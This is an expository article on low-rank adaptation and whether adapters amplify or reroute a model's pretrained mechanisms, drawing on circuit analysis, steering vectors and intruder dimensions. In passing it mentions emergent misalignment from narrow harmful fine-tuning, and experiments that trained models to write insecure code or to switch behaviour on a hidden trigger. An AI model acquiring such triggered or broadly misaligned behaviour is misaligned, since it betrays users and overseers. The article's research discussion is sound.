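# Low-rank adaptation and whether it preserves or reroutes a model's pretrained mechanisms

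## How low-rank adaptation works, and what it would mean to preserve a mechanism

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method of fine-tuning, which means training an already trained neural network further so that it does a particular job better. LoRA leaves the network's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called the adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021) because retraining all 175 billion weights of the language model GPT-3 for every new task had become prohibitively expensive. Each LoRA-adapted version of GPT-3 added about 35 megabytes of storage, while a separately retrained copy took 350 gigabytes. LoRA is now the leading way to fine-tune a large model by training only a small number of weights.

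Because an adapter holds so few numbers, people often assume that it leaves the model's existing workings in place and changes only how the model uses them. This assumption matters to researchers who study how a model computes its answers, because they usually study one version of the model and want their findings to hold for the many adapted versions that other people make. It also matters for explaining emergent misalignment, in which adapters trained on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model misbehave broadly, since explanations of this effect depend on what the adapter does inside the model. Some researchers think that adapters strengthen what the model already has. Others think that adapters add dominant directions of their own, or that training settings such as the learning rate matter more than low rank does.

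### From a weight matrix to an adapter

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Much of the computation in a layer is multiplying vectors by weight matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns turns a vector x of 4,096 numbers into another vector of the same length, Wx, in which each number is a weighted sum of all the numbers in x. The weights therefore determine which patterns in the input a layer responds to and what it outputs in response.

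Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. The training program measures the model's error on a batch of examples (the loss), computes how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient), changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times. Each weight matrix becomes W₀ + ΔW, where W₀ is the pretrained matrix and ΔW is the accumulated change, which can be any matrix of the same shape as W₀.

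LoRA requires ΔW to be a scaled product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, then A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns. Before training, the user chooses the constant α and the rank r, which is usually far smaller than m or n. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so BA is zero at first and training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

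At rank 16, A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to sixteen, and B maps those sixteen back to 4,096. The adapter's output therefore depends on only sixteen linear combinations of the input, and it is a combination of only sixteen directions in the output space.

Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter trains 16 × 4,096 numbers in A and as many in B, a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the full count. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that a low-rank adapter would be enough because the change a task requires has a low "intrinsic rank", and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could suffice. They attached adapters only to the matrices of the attention modules, which move information between positions in the text. *LoRA Without Regret*, a later study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that attention-only adapters did worse than adapters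 on the MLP layers, which transform the information at each position, even with about the same number of trained parameters. Many users now put adapters on every layer.

After training, one can multiply out (α/r)BA and add it to W₀, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Subtracting it recovers W₀, so in this sense LoRA trivially preserves the pretrained model. It is harder to tell whether the model's pretrained mechanisms are preserved while the adapter is in use. Each adapted layer then computes W₀x + (α/r)BAx, and the second term can reinforce, outweigh or cancel the first. Adapters in early layers also change the x that later layers receive, so even a matrix with no adapter may receive inputs unlike those it received in pretraining.

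The factor α/r scales the second term. The product BA is a sum of r simpler products, one for each column of B and the matching row of A, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average. Thinking Machines point out that the expected size of this average after the first training step does not depend on r, which is why their learning curves for different ranks began almost identically. According to *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), people either fix α, typically at 32 or 64, or tie it to the rank by setting α = r or α = 2r. With α fixed at 32, the factor drops from 2 at rank 16 to 0.125 at rank 256, whereas setting α = 2r keeps it at 2 for every rank.

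Some researchers think dividing by r is a mistake. Kalajdzievski, in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023), observed that under α/r a higher rank made little difference to the fine-tuning loss, and derived α/√r as the scaling that keeps training stable as the rank grows. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) recommends much larger values still, about 90 times the α = r convention at rank 8. Much of this disagreement is about step size, because changing α under Adam (the usual optimiser) is roughly the same as changing the learning rate, as Hu and colleagues noted. But the choice of scaling does mean that two adapters of equal rank can change the weights by very different amounts.

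### Three senses of a small update

A "small" update can be one with few parameters, low rank, or a small norm, which means that the numbers in ΔW are small overall. We need the singular value decomposition, a standard way of describing what a matrix does, to see how an update can be small in one sense but not another.

A matrix that acts on the plane turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse. The matrix's larger singular value is half the length of the ellipse's long axis, and its smaller singular value is half the length of the short axis. The output singular vectors point along the ellipse's axes, and the input singular vectors point to the places on the circle that the matrix sends to the tips of those axes. Every matrix M, in any number of dimensions, can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, which is a rotation, a stretch along the coordinate axes, and another rotation (either rotation may include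 a reflection). The superscript T marks a transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. A rank-one matrix flattens a circle to a line segment. A LoRA update of rank 16 flattens a 4,096-dimensional unit ball to an ellipsoid with at most sixteen semi-axes, but these can be of any length. The longest semi-axis has length equal to the largest singular value of (α/r)BA, which is the update strength in that layer.

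LoRA guarantees few parameters and low rank together, though the two are separate properties. A method that trained only the 4,096 numbers on a matrix's diagonal would use far fewer parameters than a rank-16 adapter and could still produce an update of full rank. The norm LoRA does not limit at all. One line shows it:

W₀ = I, ΔW = 100uuᵀ

Here I is the 4,096 by 4,096 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and u is any vector of length 1. All the singular values of W₀ equal 1, and its overall norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 64. The update has rank one and fits in an adapter of 8,192 numbers, but its only nonzero singular value and its norm are both 100, so it is larger than W₀ by both measures. The input's component along u now dominates the output.

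*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar construction, with a random direction in place of u, to explain how an adapter could introduce an "intruder dimension", a singular vector unlike any in the pretrained matrix.

In practice, adapters often have modest norms. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in one comparison using reinforcement learning (training by reward), LoRA moved the model's weights about seven times less than full fine-tuning did. Some of that gap may exist because full fine-tuning also changed the embedding and output layers, which had no adapters. A different α or learning rate could also have changed the ratio at the same rank.

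### The first training step

LoRA also differs from full fine-tuning in the direction of its updates, and the difference is there from the first step. Shuttleworth and colleagues derive it as follows. Let X hold a layer's inputs for one batch of examples, let Y = WX be its outputs, and let L be the loss. The gradient with respect to the whole weight matrix is G = (∂L/∂Y)Xᵀ. With learning rate η, one step of plain gradient descent in full fine-tuning gives

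ΔW = −ηG

LoRA has a gradient for each thin matrix: (α/r)GAᵀ for B, and (α/r)BᵀG for A. Since B starts at zero, the gradient for A is zero too, and A stays at its random starting value A₀ during this step. B moves from zero to −η(α/r)GA₀ᵀ. Multiplying by A₀ and by the scaling factor gives the change to the layer:

ΔW = −η(α/r)² G A₀ᵀA₀

When people say that LoRA projects the gradient, they are referring to the extra term A₀ᵀA₀, which keeps the part of G that lies along the r random input directions in the rows of A₀ and discards the rest. The term is only approximately a projection, because the random rows are only nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, but with 16 rows in 4,096 dimensions the discrepancy is slight. On average, such a projection keeps 16/4,096, or about 0.4%, of a fixed direction's squared length.

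After one step of full fine-tuning on a single token with input x, the layer's response to another input z changes in proportion to the overlap between x and z, so it does not change if the two are orthogonal. After one step of LoRA, the change is instead proportional to the overlap between A₀x and A₀z, which compress the two inputs to sixteen numbers each. The compressions of orthogonal inputs can overlap by chance, so the first LoRA step changes the response to unrelated inputs, which the first full step does not. For orthogonal inputs of equal length, the typical overlap between compressions is about 1/√r of what it would be for identical inputs, or a quarter at rank 16.

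How much this matters later in training is less clear. Averaged over many random draws, A₀ᵀA₀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the projection favours no direction systematically, but each run uses only one draw. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) criticises standard LoRA on this point, arguing that how well the adapter approximates full fine-tuning depends on whether A₀ᵀA₀ happens to keep the directions that matter. After the first step, however, B is no longer zero, so A begins to move and the adapter can turn towards more useful directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that the random seed used to initialise the adapter made no difference to the structure of the resulting matrices, which suggests that the effect of a poor draw largely disappears. The restriction to a few directions at a time remains, since *LoRA-Pro* (2024) shows that each later step is equivalent to a step of full fine-tuning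 with a substitute gradient of rank at most 2r.

### Mechanisms, circuits and three outcomes

A mechanism, in the sense used here, is the internal computation by which a model produces a behaviour. Researchers commonly describe a mechanism as a circuit, which is a set of model components and connections that accounts for performance on a task. In their interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's whole computation. Its nodes are components such as attention heads or MLP layers, and its edges are the flow of information between them. One way to test a proposed circuit is to neutralise everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

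Suppose a base model chooses between "is" and "are" with a simple circuit. One attention head copies the subject's number, singular or plural, to the position where the verb belongs, and an MLP layer turns that signal into a verb form. Training an adapter on legal contracts then halves the model's agreement errors. At least three different changes inside the model could explain this improvement.

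Adaptation may have amplified the mechanism, so that the same parts do the same job more strongly. The head attends more strongly to the subject and writes a clearer signal, which the same MLP layer picks up. This is the best case for someone who studied the base model, because the circuit diagram is still accurate and interventions still work in the same places. Numerical settings need checking, however. A probe (a small classifier that reads some property from the model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers) may now raise too many alarms because its threshold was set for the base model's weaker signal.

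Or the adapter may have supplemented the mechanism. The original head works as before, and a second head, inactive on this task in the base model, now identifies subjects that a long clause separates from their verbs. The researcher's findings remain true but are incomplete. Switching off the first head now impairs agreement instead of eliminating it, so anyone relying on that intervention to remove a behaviour would overestimate their control. The original circuit is still a good place to start looking for what has been added.

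In the rerouted case, the adapted model produces the behaviour through different connections or components. An early layer now detects contract terms such as "the Tenant" and "the Parties" and passes their grammatical number straight to the final layers, and switching off the original head makes no difference. This is the worst case for the researcher, partly because it can be hard to notice. The old head may still produce its signal, and a probe trained on the base model would then still decode "plural" correctly from a component that no longer affects the verb. The researcher has to redo the analysis on the adapted model.

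Better scores on a grammar test would not show which of the three cases had occurred. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that a model can keep a capability while changing how it implements it, so an explanation that holds at one stage of training may fail at another. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour without replacing the original mechanism. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small artificial models whose original abilities they knew in advance. One model could count a particular letter, and they fine-tuned it to count a different one, on strings where the two counts always differed by the same amount. The model could get the new answer by computing the old count and adding the difference. Its behaviour changed completely, but the old mechanism remained intact under a thin added layer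 that they call a "wrapper". They used ordinary fine-tuning without adapters, but their experiments show why a change in behaviour is poor evidence of a change in mechanism.

Even after a circuit has been found, deciding which components belong to it takes some judgement. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how a language model keeps track of which object is in which box, and pruned from the circuit any attention head that contributed less than 1%. With any such cut-off, a head that did the same job too weakly to count in the base model, but passes the threshold after fine-tuning, will look like a new part when it is an amplified old one. Rerouting raises a different difficulty, because two models can share the same important heads and connect them differently. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*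 (2025) found that, as models learned mathematical tasks, changes to the edges of their circuits played a larger role than changes to the nodes.

Low rank does not by itself make rerouting unlikely. Let σ₁ be the largest singular value of W₀, with input direction v₁ and output direction u₁. Adding ½σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ makes the existing response 1.5 times as strong. Adding λuvᵀ, where λ is large and v is an input direction that W₀ barely responds to, gives the layer a response it did not have. Adding σ₁u₁(w − v₁)ᵀ makes the layer produce u₁ in response to a different input direction w instead of v₁. A single matrix is not a circuit, so these are only the simplest counterparts of the three outcomes. But each update has rank one, so a rank-16 adapter can combine all three in the same matrix.

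## The view that adapters strengthen what the model already has

Low rank does not rule out rerouting, so researchers who think that adapters mostly amplify existing mechanisms argue instead that the model learned most of what it needs during pretraining. If the base model can nearly do a task, the easiest way to lower the loss may be to make more use of the mechanisms it already has. This idea is older than LoRA and helped to inspire it.

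### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked why a few thousand examples are enough to fine-tune a model with hundreds of millions of weights. They measured how many numbers a task really needs. Let θ₀ be the list of all the pretrained weights. Instead of training these, they trained a short list z of d numbers and used a fixed random projection P to spread them over the whole model:

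θ = θ₀ + P(z)

The list z starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model. The task's intrinsic dimension, d₉₀, is the smallest d at which training reaches 90% of the full fine-tuning score. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the target is 76.5%.

RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, needed 207 numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases of each other. BERT-Base, a smaller and older model, needed 1,608. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks during pretraining. It fell steadily, although the pretraining data included none of these tasks. They concluded that pretraining works like compression, in that a model that has learned more about language needs a shorter description of any particular language task.

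This is good evidence that most of the information needed for such tasks comes from pretraining, but weaker evidence about mechanisms. The 90% criterion is lenient on a task with two possible answers, where random guessing is right half the time. Measured from that 50% baseline, an accuracy of 76.5% represents only about three quarters of the improvement that full fine-tuning achieves. The random projection also changes nearly every weight in the model, and the change to each weight matrix typically has full rank. The experiments therefore showed that training a few numbers can be enough, but not whether changing each matrix in only a few directions would be enough.

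### The amplification factor

Hu and colleagues proposed that they would be, and after training their adapters on GPT-3 they examined how the update ΔW related to the pretrained matrix W₀. Let the columns of U and V be the output and input singular vectors of ΔW, r of each. The small matrix UᵀW₀V then describes what W₀ already did with the adapter's input directions, as far as this shows up along the adapter's output directions. Hu and colleagues defined the amplification factor as

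‖ΔW‖ / ‖UᵀW₀V‖

where the double bars stand for the overall norm. For one attention matrix halfway up GPT-3, with a rank-4 adapter, the update had norm 6.91. W₀ had norm 61.95 overall but only 0.32 within the adapter's directions, so the amplification factor was about 21.5. Four random directions would have captured even less of W₀ (0.02), whereas its own top four directions captured 21.67.

The modern form of this view comes from "LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models", which concluded that the adapter amplifies features the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasise. The adapter's directions overlap with the pretrained weights W₀ much more than random directions do, but they are not the directions in which W₀ is already strong.

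The amplification factor of 21.5 is weak evidence that the adapter strengthens what W₀ already does, because the factor rises as W₀ does less in the adapter's directions. An adapter with the same norm but four random directions would have had a factor of about 350. A high factor is therefore what one would expect if the adapter were adding something new. The better evidence for amplification is the comparison between 0.32 and 0.02, which suggests that training found directions W₀ already used a little. But even if the two contributions line up perfectly, the adapter now supplies about 95% of the response in those directions.

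W₀ and the adapter may pair input and output directions differently. For example, if W₀ turns input direction v₁ into u₂ and v₂ into u₁, while the adapter turns v₁ into u₁ and v₂ into u₂, the norm of UᵀW₀V would be large even though the adapter would be adding responses that the layer did not have. Showing amplification would require checking that UᵀW₀V is close to a multiple of the diagonal matrix of ΔW's singular values, which the norm alone cannot show.

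At rank 64 the amplification factor was only about 2. Hu and colleagues took this as a sign that the task needed very few directions and that the others were mostly not amplifying anything. Adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 agreed well on their top direction but poorly on the others, which might be largely noise from training. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task. They wrote that if the new task were in a language the model had not seen in pretraining, retraining the whole model could certainly do better. So the amplification view was, from the start, about tasks close to what the model already does.

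### Adapters that act as steering vectors

More direct evidence comes from looking at what an adapter adds to a model's activations. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour, for example towards caution, without changing any weights. Researchers usually think of steering as strengthening a feature the model already represents.

A rank-one LoRA adapter has a single column b and a single row a, and on input x it adds (a·x)b, leaving aside the scaling factor. The direction b is fixed, and the input affects only how much of it is added. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes a rank-one adapter as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. At higher ranks, each row of A sets a strength and the matching column of B sets a direction, as *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under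 Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. A rank-64 adapter could therefore combine 64 different steering directions in proportions that vary with the input. If it used only one direction, by about the same amount on every input, it would amount to an ordinary steering vector.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found adapters that came close to this. They studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model learns something its training examples only imply and then uses it in quite different contexts. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option, without labelling which was which, and tested whether it would then describe itself as risk-seeking or cautious. In another, the model learned to predict the outputs of a function, such as 3x + 2, that had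 been given a made-up name, and then had to describe the function. In a third, it was trained on the distances between "City 12345" and other cities, and then had to identify City 12345.

Their adapters had rank 64 and acted only on MLP layers. Some covered every layer, and others just one matrix in one layer. For each task, they took the single-layer adapter that worked best and recorded the vector it added at 40 token positions, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Trafalgar campaign. They then compared all 780 pairs of vectors. Nearly every pair had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the vectors lay along nearly the same line. The adapter could have used 64 directions, but it used one, both on its own task and on the unrelated passage.

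Vectors on the same line can still differ in length and sign, so this did not show that the adapter was adding a constant. To test that, Wang and colleagues extracted the common direction, gave it the average length that the adapter had used, and added it to the original model for every input. On the function task, the extracted vector matched the adapter in early layers, though its results varied more and it generalised less well. They also trained steering vectors from scratch, without an adapter, and these did as well as the adapters or better on the risk, function and city tasks.

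To explain this, they hypothesise that the base model already represents general concepts such as risk, and that many of its circuits use these representations. Training would then find a vector that pushes activations towards the concept, which helps on the training task and on everything else that depends on the concept. The vector for safe behaviour was partly interpretable. Its closest tokens in the model's output vocabulary included "cautious" and words for lowering or reducing in several languages, but also "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo matched nothing recognisable.

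Several of their own results weaken the hypothesis. The extracted vectors lost some of the adapter's ability to generalise, so the part of the adapter that varies with the input probably helped. Any method that replaces an adapter with a fixed vector has this problem. *First-Order Steering* (2026), for example, derives steering vectors by estimating how activations start to change as the adapter's strength increases, but it has to fit a single vector to a whole sample of inputs. The vectors that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch avoided the problem partly because the experimenters chose where to add them. In the function and city tasks, they added the vector only at the made-up name, a restriction that an adapter has to learn.

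A more serious difficulty for the steering hypothesis is that adapters on all layers, the kind most people train, hardly generalised on the function and city tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that single-layer adapters do better because they avoid overfitting. If so, the all-layer adapters fit the training data in some other way, which the hypothesis does not describe. The best evidence that adapters are steering vectors comes from unusually restricted adapters in the layers where they worked best.

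The learned vectors also differed from what one would expect under the hypothesis. For a function with a made-up name, an obvious candidate is the difference between the model's activations on the real function and on the name, but the learned vectors had very little similarity to this difference. Vectors trained from different random seeds also had little similarity to each other. If the base model had one direction for the concept and training found it, the runs should have agreed. Many directions in an early layer may lead to the same concept in later layers, but nobody has shown this for these vectors.

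Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the analysis with smaller adapters and other tasks. They define behavioural self-awareness as a model's ability to describe a behaviour it has learned without being trained to describe it. They trained models to make risky economic choices, write insecure code, or play a game in which the model gets a user to say a secret word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it first, then asked the models about their own behaviour. The table gives the share of answers that counted as self-aware.

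| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" game | "Spring" game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-rank adapters on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Steering vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A rank-one adapter can add only one direction, so it is less surprising that a single vector can replace it. The more informative result is that such a small adapter did nearly as well as adapters on every layer, at least outside the word game. Replacing the adapters with the extracted vectors again reduced performance slightly.

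These vectors probably don't strengthen self-awareness. The vectors for risky choices and for insecure code were nearly orthogonal, and using one in place of the other produced self-aware answers only 10% to 22% of the time. Many of the test questions, such as whether the model prefers risk or safety, also required a one-word answer. A vector that pushes activations towards the idea of risk would change both the model's choices and its answer to that question, even without self-awareness. This explanation weakens the result about self-awareness but fits the amplification view rather well. Some researchers similarly explain emergent misalignment by a persona direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones.

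### Reasoning with very small updates

The tasks so far involve a trait or a single fact. Reasoning is a harder case because a model that has learned to work through mathematical problems at length seems to have gained an ability. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) tested how small an update could produce most of this gain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, once with full fine-tuning and once with rank-one adapters on all seven weight matrices in each layer. After training, they also removed either the attention adapters or the MLP adapters and retested the model.

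| Benchmark (% correct) | Base model | Full fine-tuning | Rank-1 adapter | Share of gain recovered | Attention adapters removed | MLP adapters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (competition mathematics) | 23.3 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 73% | 36.7 | 13.3 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4 | 92.2 | 91.0 | 86% | 90.0 | 84.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0 | 59.1 | 58.1 | 90% | 51.5 | 50.5 |

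The adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the gain with less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model has in total. The 73% figure is the least certain because it comes from AIME'24, which has only 30 questions, and represents eight of eleven extra correct answers. Ward and colleagues conclude that small changes can elicit most of a reasoning model's new capabilities, and the word "elicit" implies that the base model already had them.

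The ablations complicate this view. MLP adapters clearly mattered more than attention adapters, but on GPQA-Diamond they kept only 28% of the full adapter's gain on their own. Attention adapters alone kept 17%, so more than half of the gain depended on having both. On AIME'24, attention adapters alone left the model worse than the base model, at 13.3% against 23.3%. If the adapter only strengthened separate features, one would expect the gains from the two sets to add up to something closer to the full gain.

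Because each rank-one adapter reduces its input to a single number, Ward and colleagues could look for the text that made this number large. A language model judged the patterns and found a single clear meaning for about 22% of the adapters, about the same rate as for ordinary neurons in the base model. One adapter responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they start to reconsider an answer. These results show what the adapters detect, but tests of what their outputs do were inconclusive. When the researchers used the adapters' output directions for steering, they saw no effect until they used more than 50 times the normal strength, at which point the model tended to keep backtracking. Their experiments therefore do not show that the adapters work as a collection of steering vectors.

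The adapter's small size doesn't rule out new mechanisms either. In a model with 32 billion parameters, 0.03% is nearly ten million numbers, which is plenty of room for new computation. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make a better argument from size in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, because they trained far fewer parameters. They kept the leading singular vectors of each pretrained matrix fixed and trained only a few numbers that determine how to recombine them, sharing these numbers across layers. With reinforcement learning, training 13 numbers raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, far too little to hold a method for solving word problems, so nearly all of the method must have come from the pretrained weights.

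The result depends on the training method and the model. Supervised training on worked answers reached only 83% with 13 trained numbers and 84% with 120. Reinforcement learning seems to need little capacity in general, since LoRA can match full fine-tuning there even at minimal ranks, according to the review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that training changes only its style, perhaps by making its answers longer, but they present this as a theory and tested only mathematics.

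Steering vectors give similar results. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze every weight in four models and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, which is added to the model's activations at every token. When they trained and tested on MATH, a set of competition math problems, the vectors achieved 80% to 92% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three models and exceeded it on the fourth. Rank-4 adapters, which the researchers describe as adaptive steering vectors, scored higher than the fixed vectors on three of the four models. The researchers took these results as support for the view that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills the base model already has.

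### Does steering only amplify?

That conclusion depends on what Sinii and colleagues call a "working assumption" that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains. Their scores are evidence for latent skills only if this assumption holds. Otherwise, they show only that a small number of parameters was enough. In the abstract of their November 2025 conference paper, Sinii and colleagues drew the more secure conclusion that millions of adapter weights are unnecessary.

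As a general principle, the assumption is false. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) studied networks with fixed, random weights, training only the biases, which are constants added to each unit's input. They proved that, with high probability, a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. Roughly, a large enough random layer will by chance contain units that together compute almost any given function, and suitable biases can switch off the rest. In one experiment they used a single random network with 32,000 hidden units for seven image-recognition tasks, changing only the biases between tasks. On most of them it did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size. It would be odd to describe the biases as amplifying an ability to recognise handwritten digits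 that the random network already had.

The theorem does not show that steering creates new mechanisms in language models. Its proof requires enormous layers, and Williams and colleagues claim only that a solution exists, not that training would find it at a realistic size. A steering vector is also more limited than a full set of biases. It cannot set each hidden unit in an MLP layer independently, because the layer usually has several times more hidden units than its input has dimensions. And a pretrained model, unlike a random one, has useful features that training can exploit. Amplification may well be what usually happens, but each case needs its own evidence.

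One result from Wang and colleagues is an apparent exception. They trained Gemma to make risky choices when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe choices otherwise. A steering vector produced this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, even though they added the same vector at the final token whether or not the trigger was present. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the final token attends to, so that attention heads pick up information from the trigger when it is present. When they restored the base model's attention queries at that token in every layer, the trigger stopped working. If this explanation is right, a constant vector changed the flow of information between tokens, which is closer to rerouting than to amplification. Neither the model with the vector nor the one with an adapter generalised to questions about its own trigger.

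Even when an ability was clearly in the base model, a vector can bring it out without strengthening the mechanism behind it. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) trained a steering vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed about half of the gap between the base model and full fine-tuning on six mathematics benchmarks, mostly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Putting "To" at the start of the base model's answer raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. This is strong evidence of latent ability, because one word could not have taught the model mathematics. But a vector at the last layer acts after all the other layers, so it changes which answer the model starts to write without strengthening any computation inside those layers.

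A vector one layer earlier, by contrast, left attention patterns largely unchanged and acted mainly through the final layer's MLP, where it also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution". Sinii and colleagues found this by inserting the vector at different points in the final layer. Vectors at most earlier layers brought similar gains in accuracy, but their average effect on the model's final activations was quite different from that of the last-layer vector, with a cosine similarity of around 0.21. Training a new vector orthogonal to the original one at the same layer gave worse results, so the direction mattered. They concluded that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms.

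This is a problem for every argument that relies on a vector or a tiny adapter recovering most of a larger update's score. If two vectors in the same model can improve the same benchmarks through different computations, then a steering vector that matches an adapter's score may work differently from the adapter. Sinii and colleagues could tell their vectors apart only by intervening inside the model. Determining whether an adapter still uses the base model's mechanism would likewise require tracing the circuit in both models.

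## The view that adapters add dominant directions of their own

Comparing a model's weight matrices before and after fine-tuning is much easier than tracing a circuit. When Shuttleworth and colleagues made this comparison, they found that LoRA often introduced strong intruder dimensions, singular vectors unlike any in the pretrained matrix, while full fine-tuning mostly kept the pretrained singular vectors. They argued that intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the loss of performance on the pretraining distribution or on unrelated tasks.

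This view starts from much the same facts as the amplification view. Hu and colleagues' adapter supplied nearly all of the layer's response in directions where W₀ was weak. This could be described as either amplifying a faint feature or adding a strong new direction. Choosing between these descriptions requires a rule for when a direction counts as new, which Shuttleworth and colleagues proposed.

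### What counts as an intruder

Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the output singular vectors of W₀, and let yⱼ be the output singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix with the j-th largest singular value. Then yⱼ is an intruder dimension if

maxᵢ cos(yⱼ, xᵢ) < ε

where cos is the cosine similarity and ε is a threshold between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, for example, yⱼ is an intruder if it makes an angle of more than 60 degrees with every pretrained singular vector. The sign of the cosine has to be ignored, because flipping both the input and the output vector of a pair leaves the matrix unchanged. *Beyond LoRA* (2026), which uses the same test, takes the absolute value.

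Shuttleworth and colleagues count a model's intruders by computing the singular value decompositions of each pretrained weight matrix and its fine-tuned version. They take the k fine-tuned vectors with the largest singular values, count those whose highest similarity to any pretrained vector is below a threshold ε, and add up the counts over all the matrices. They used k = 10 in most experiments and tried many values of ε. Looking only at the top ten makes sense because a direction with a tiny singular value has little effect on the layer's output.

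An intruder can be a new combination of directions that W₀ already uses. If W₀ is a square matrix of full rank, its output singular vectors form a complete set of perpendicular axes, so every vector in the output space is a combination of them. But a vector that combines many axes can have a low cosine with every one. In n dimensions, a vector at the same angle to all n axes has a cosine of 1/√n with each, which is 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.1 in 100 and 0.016 in 4,096.

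### An example in 100 dimensions

Let W₀ be a 100 by 100 diagonal matrix whose entries d₁, d₂, …, d₁₀₀ are evenly spaced from 1 to 3. Its singular values are these entries, and its singular vectors are the coordinate axes. Now add the rank-one update λvvᵀ, where every entry of v is 0.1, so that v has length 1 and leans equally towards all the axes. The singular values μ of the new matrix are the solutions of

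Σᵢ 0.01/(μ − dᵢ) = 1/λ

and the entries of the matching singular vector are proportional to 1/(μ − dᵢ).

With λ = 10, the largest solution is μ = 12.03. This is so far above all the old values that 1/(μ − dᵢ) varies only from 0.091 for the smallest dᵢ to 0.111 for the largest. After rescaling to length 1, the new top vector has a cosine of between 0.09 and 0.11 with every old vector, so it is an intruder at any threshold above 0.11. The old top vector moves to second place, with a cosine of 0.96 to the new second vector. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw a similar shift when they plotted the similarities between old and new vectors in LoRA-tuned matrices. A blank column marked the intruder, and the old vectors followed one place later than before.

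With λ = 0.5, the largest singular value rises only from 3 to 3.05. Because μ is now very close to the largest old values, 1/(μ − dᵢ) is much larger for those than for the rest. The new top vector has cosines of 0.60, 0.42 and 0.32 with the old top three, so the old top vector is still recognisable in it. The new vector counts as an intruder at a threshold of ε = 0.7 but not at ε = 0.5.

This example needs a much weaker update to produce an intruder than Shuttleworth and colleagues' version, which assumes that λ is larger than the largest singular value of W₀. Here that value is 3, but at ε = 0.5 the top vector becomes an intruder once λ exceeds about 0.58, because the top few singular values are so close together that a small update mixes their vectors. The intruder's singular value is then only about 3.07, so an intruder need not dominate the matrix. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and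 Alanwar (2026) use all of a real layer's singular values to derive the update strength at which intruders should appear.

### Which adapters had intruders

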